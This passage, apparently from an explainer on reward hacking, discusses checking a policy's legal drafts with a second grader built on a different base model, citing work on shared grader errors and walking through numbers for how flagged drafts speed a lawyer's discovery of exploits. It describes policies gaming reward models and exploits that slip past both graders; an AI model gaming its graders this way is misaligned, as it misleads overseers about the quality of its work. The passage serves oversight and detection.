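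A check of this kind can be too lenient, because both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that graders made from the same pretrained model shared errors and overrated the responses that any one of them scored highest. Shared preference labels can also make a check too lenient. A large reward model fitted to the same preference data as the training graders revealed less exploitation than PaLM-2, a general language model that wasn't trained on those data.

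So the second grader should have a different base model and different reviews, if possible. Giving it half of the lawyer's thousand reviews would weaken the training grader, but a prompted judge from another developer might need only a few dozen. But a good score from the second grader wouldn't prove that the drafts are sound. In the coding experiment by Wong and colleagues, judges that weren't used in training also lost much of their accuracy on the policy's answers.

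The second grader may be more useful for choosing what the lawyer reads. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of drafts and always passes the training grader, and the second grader flags half of these drafts and 2% of the others. It would flag about 2,050 of 100,000 drafts, and the lawyer could read almost half of them. She would find about 24 examples, compared with about one if she read 1,000 drafts at random, and the discovery delay would fall from 100,000 drafts to about 4,000. She would still need to read some drafts at random, because the second grader would never flag an exploit that passes both graders.
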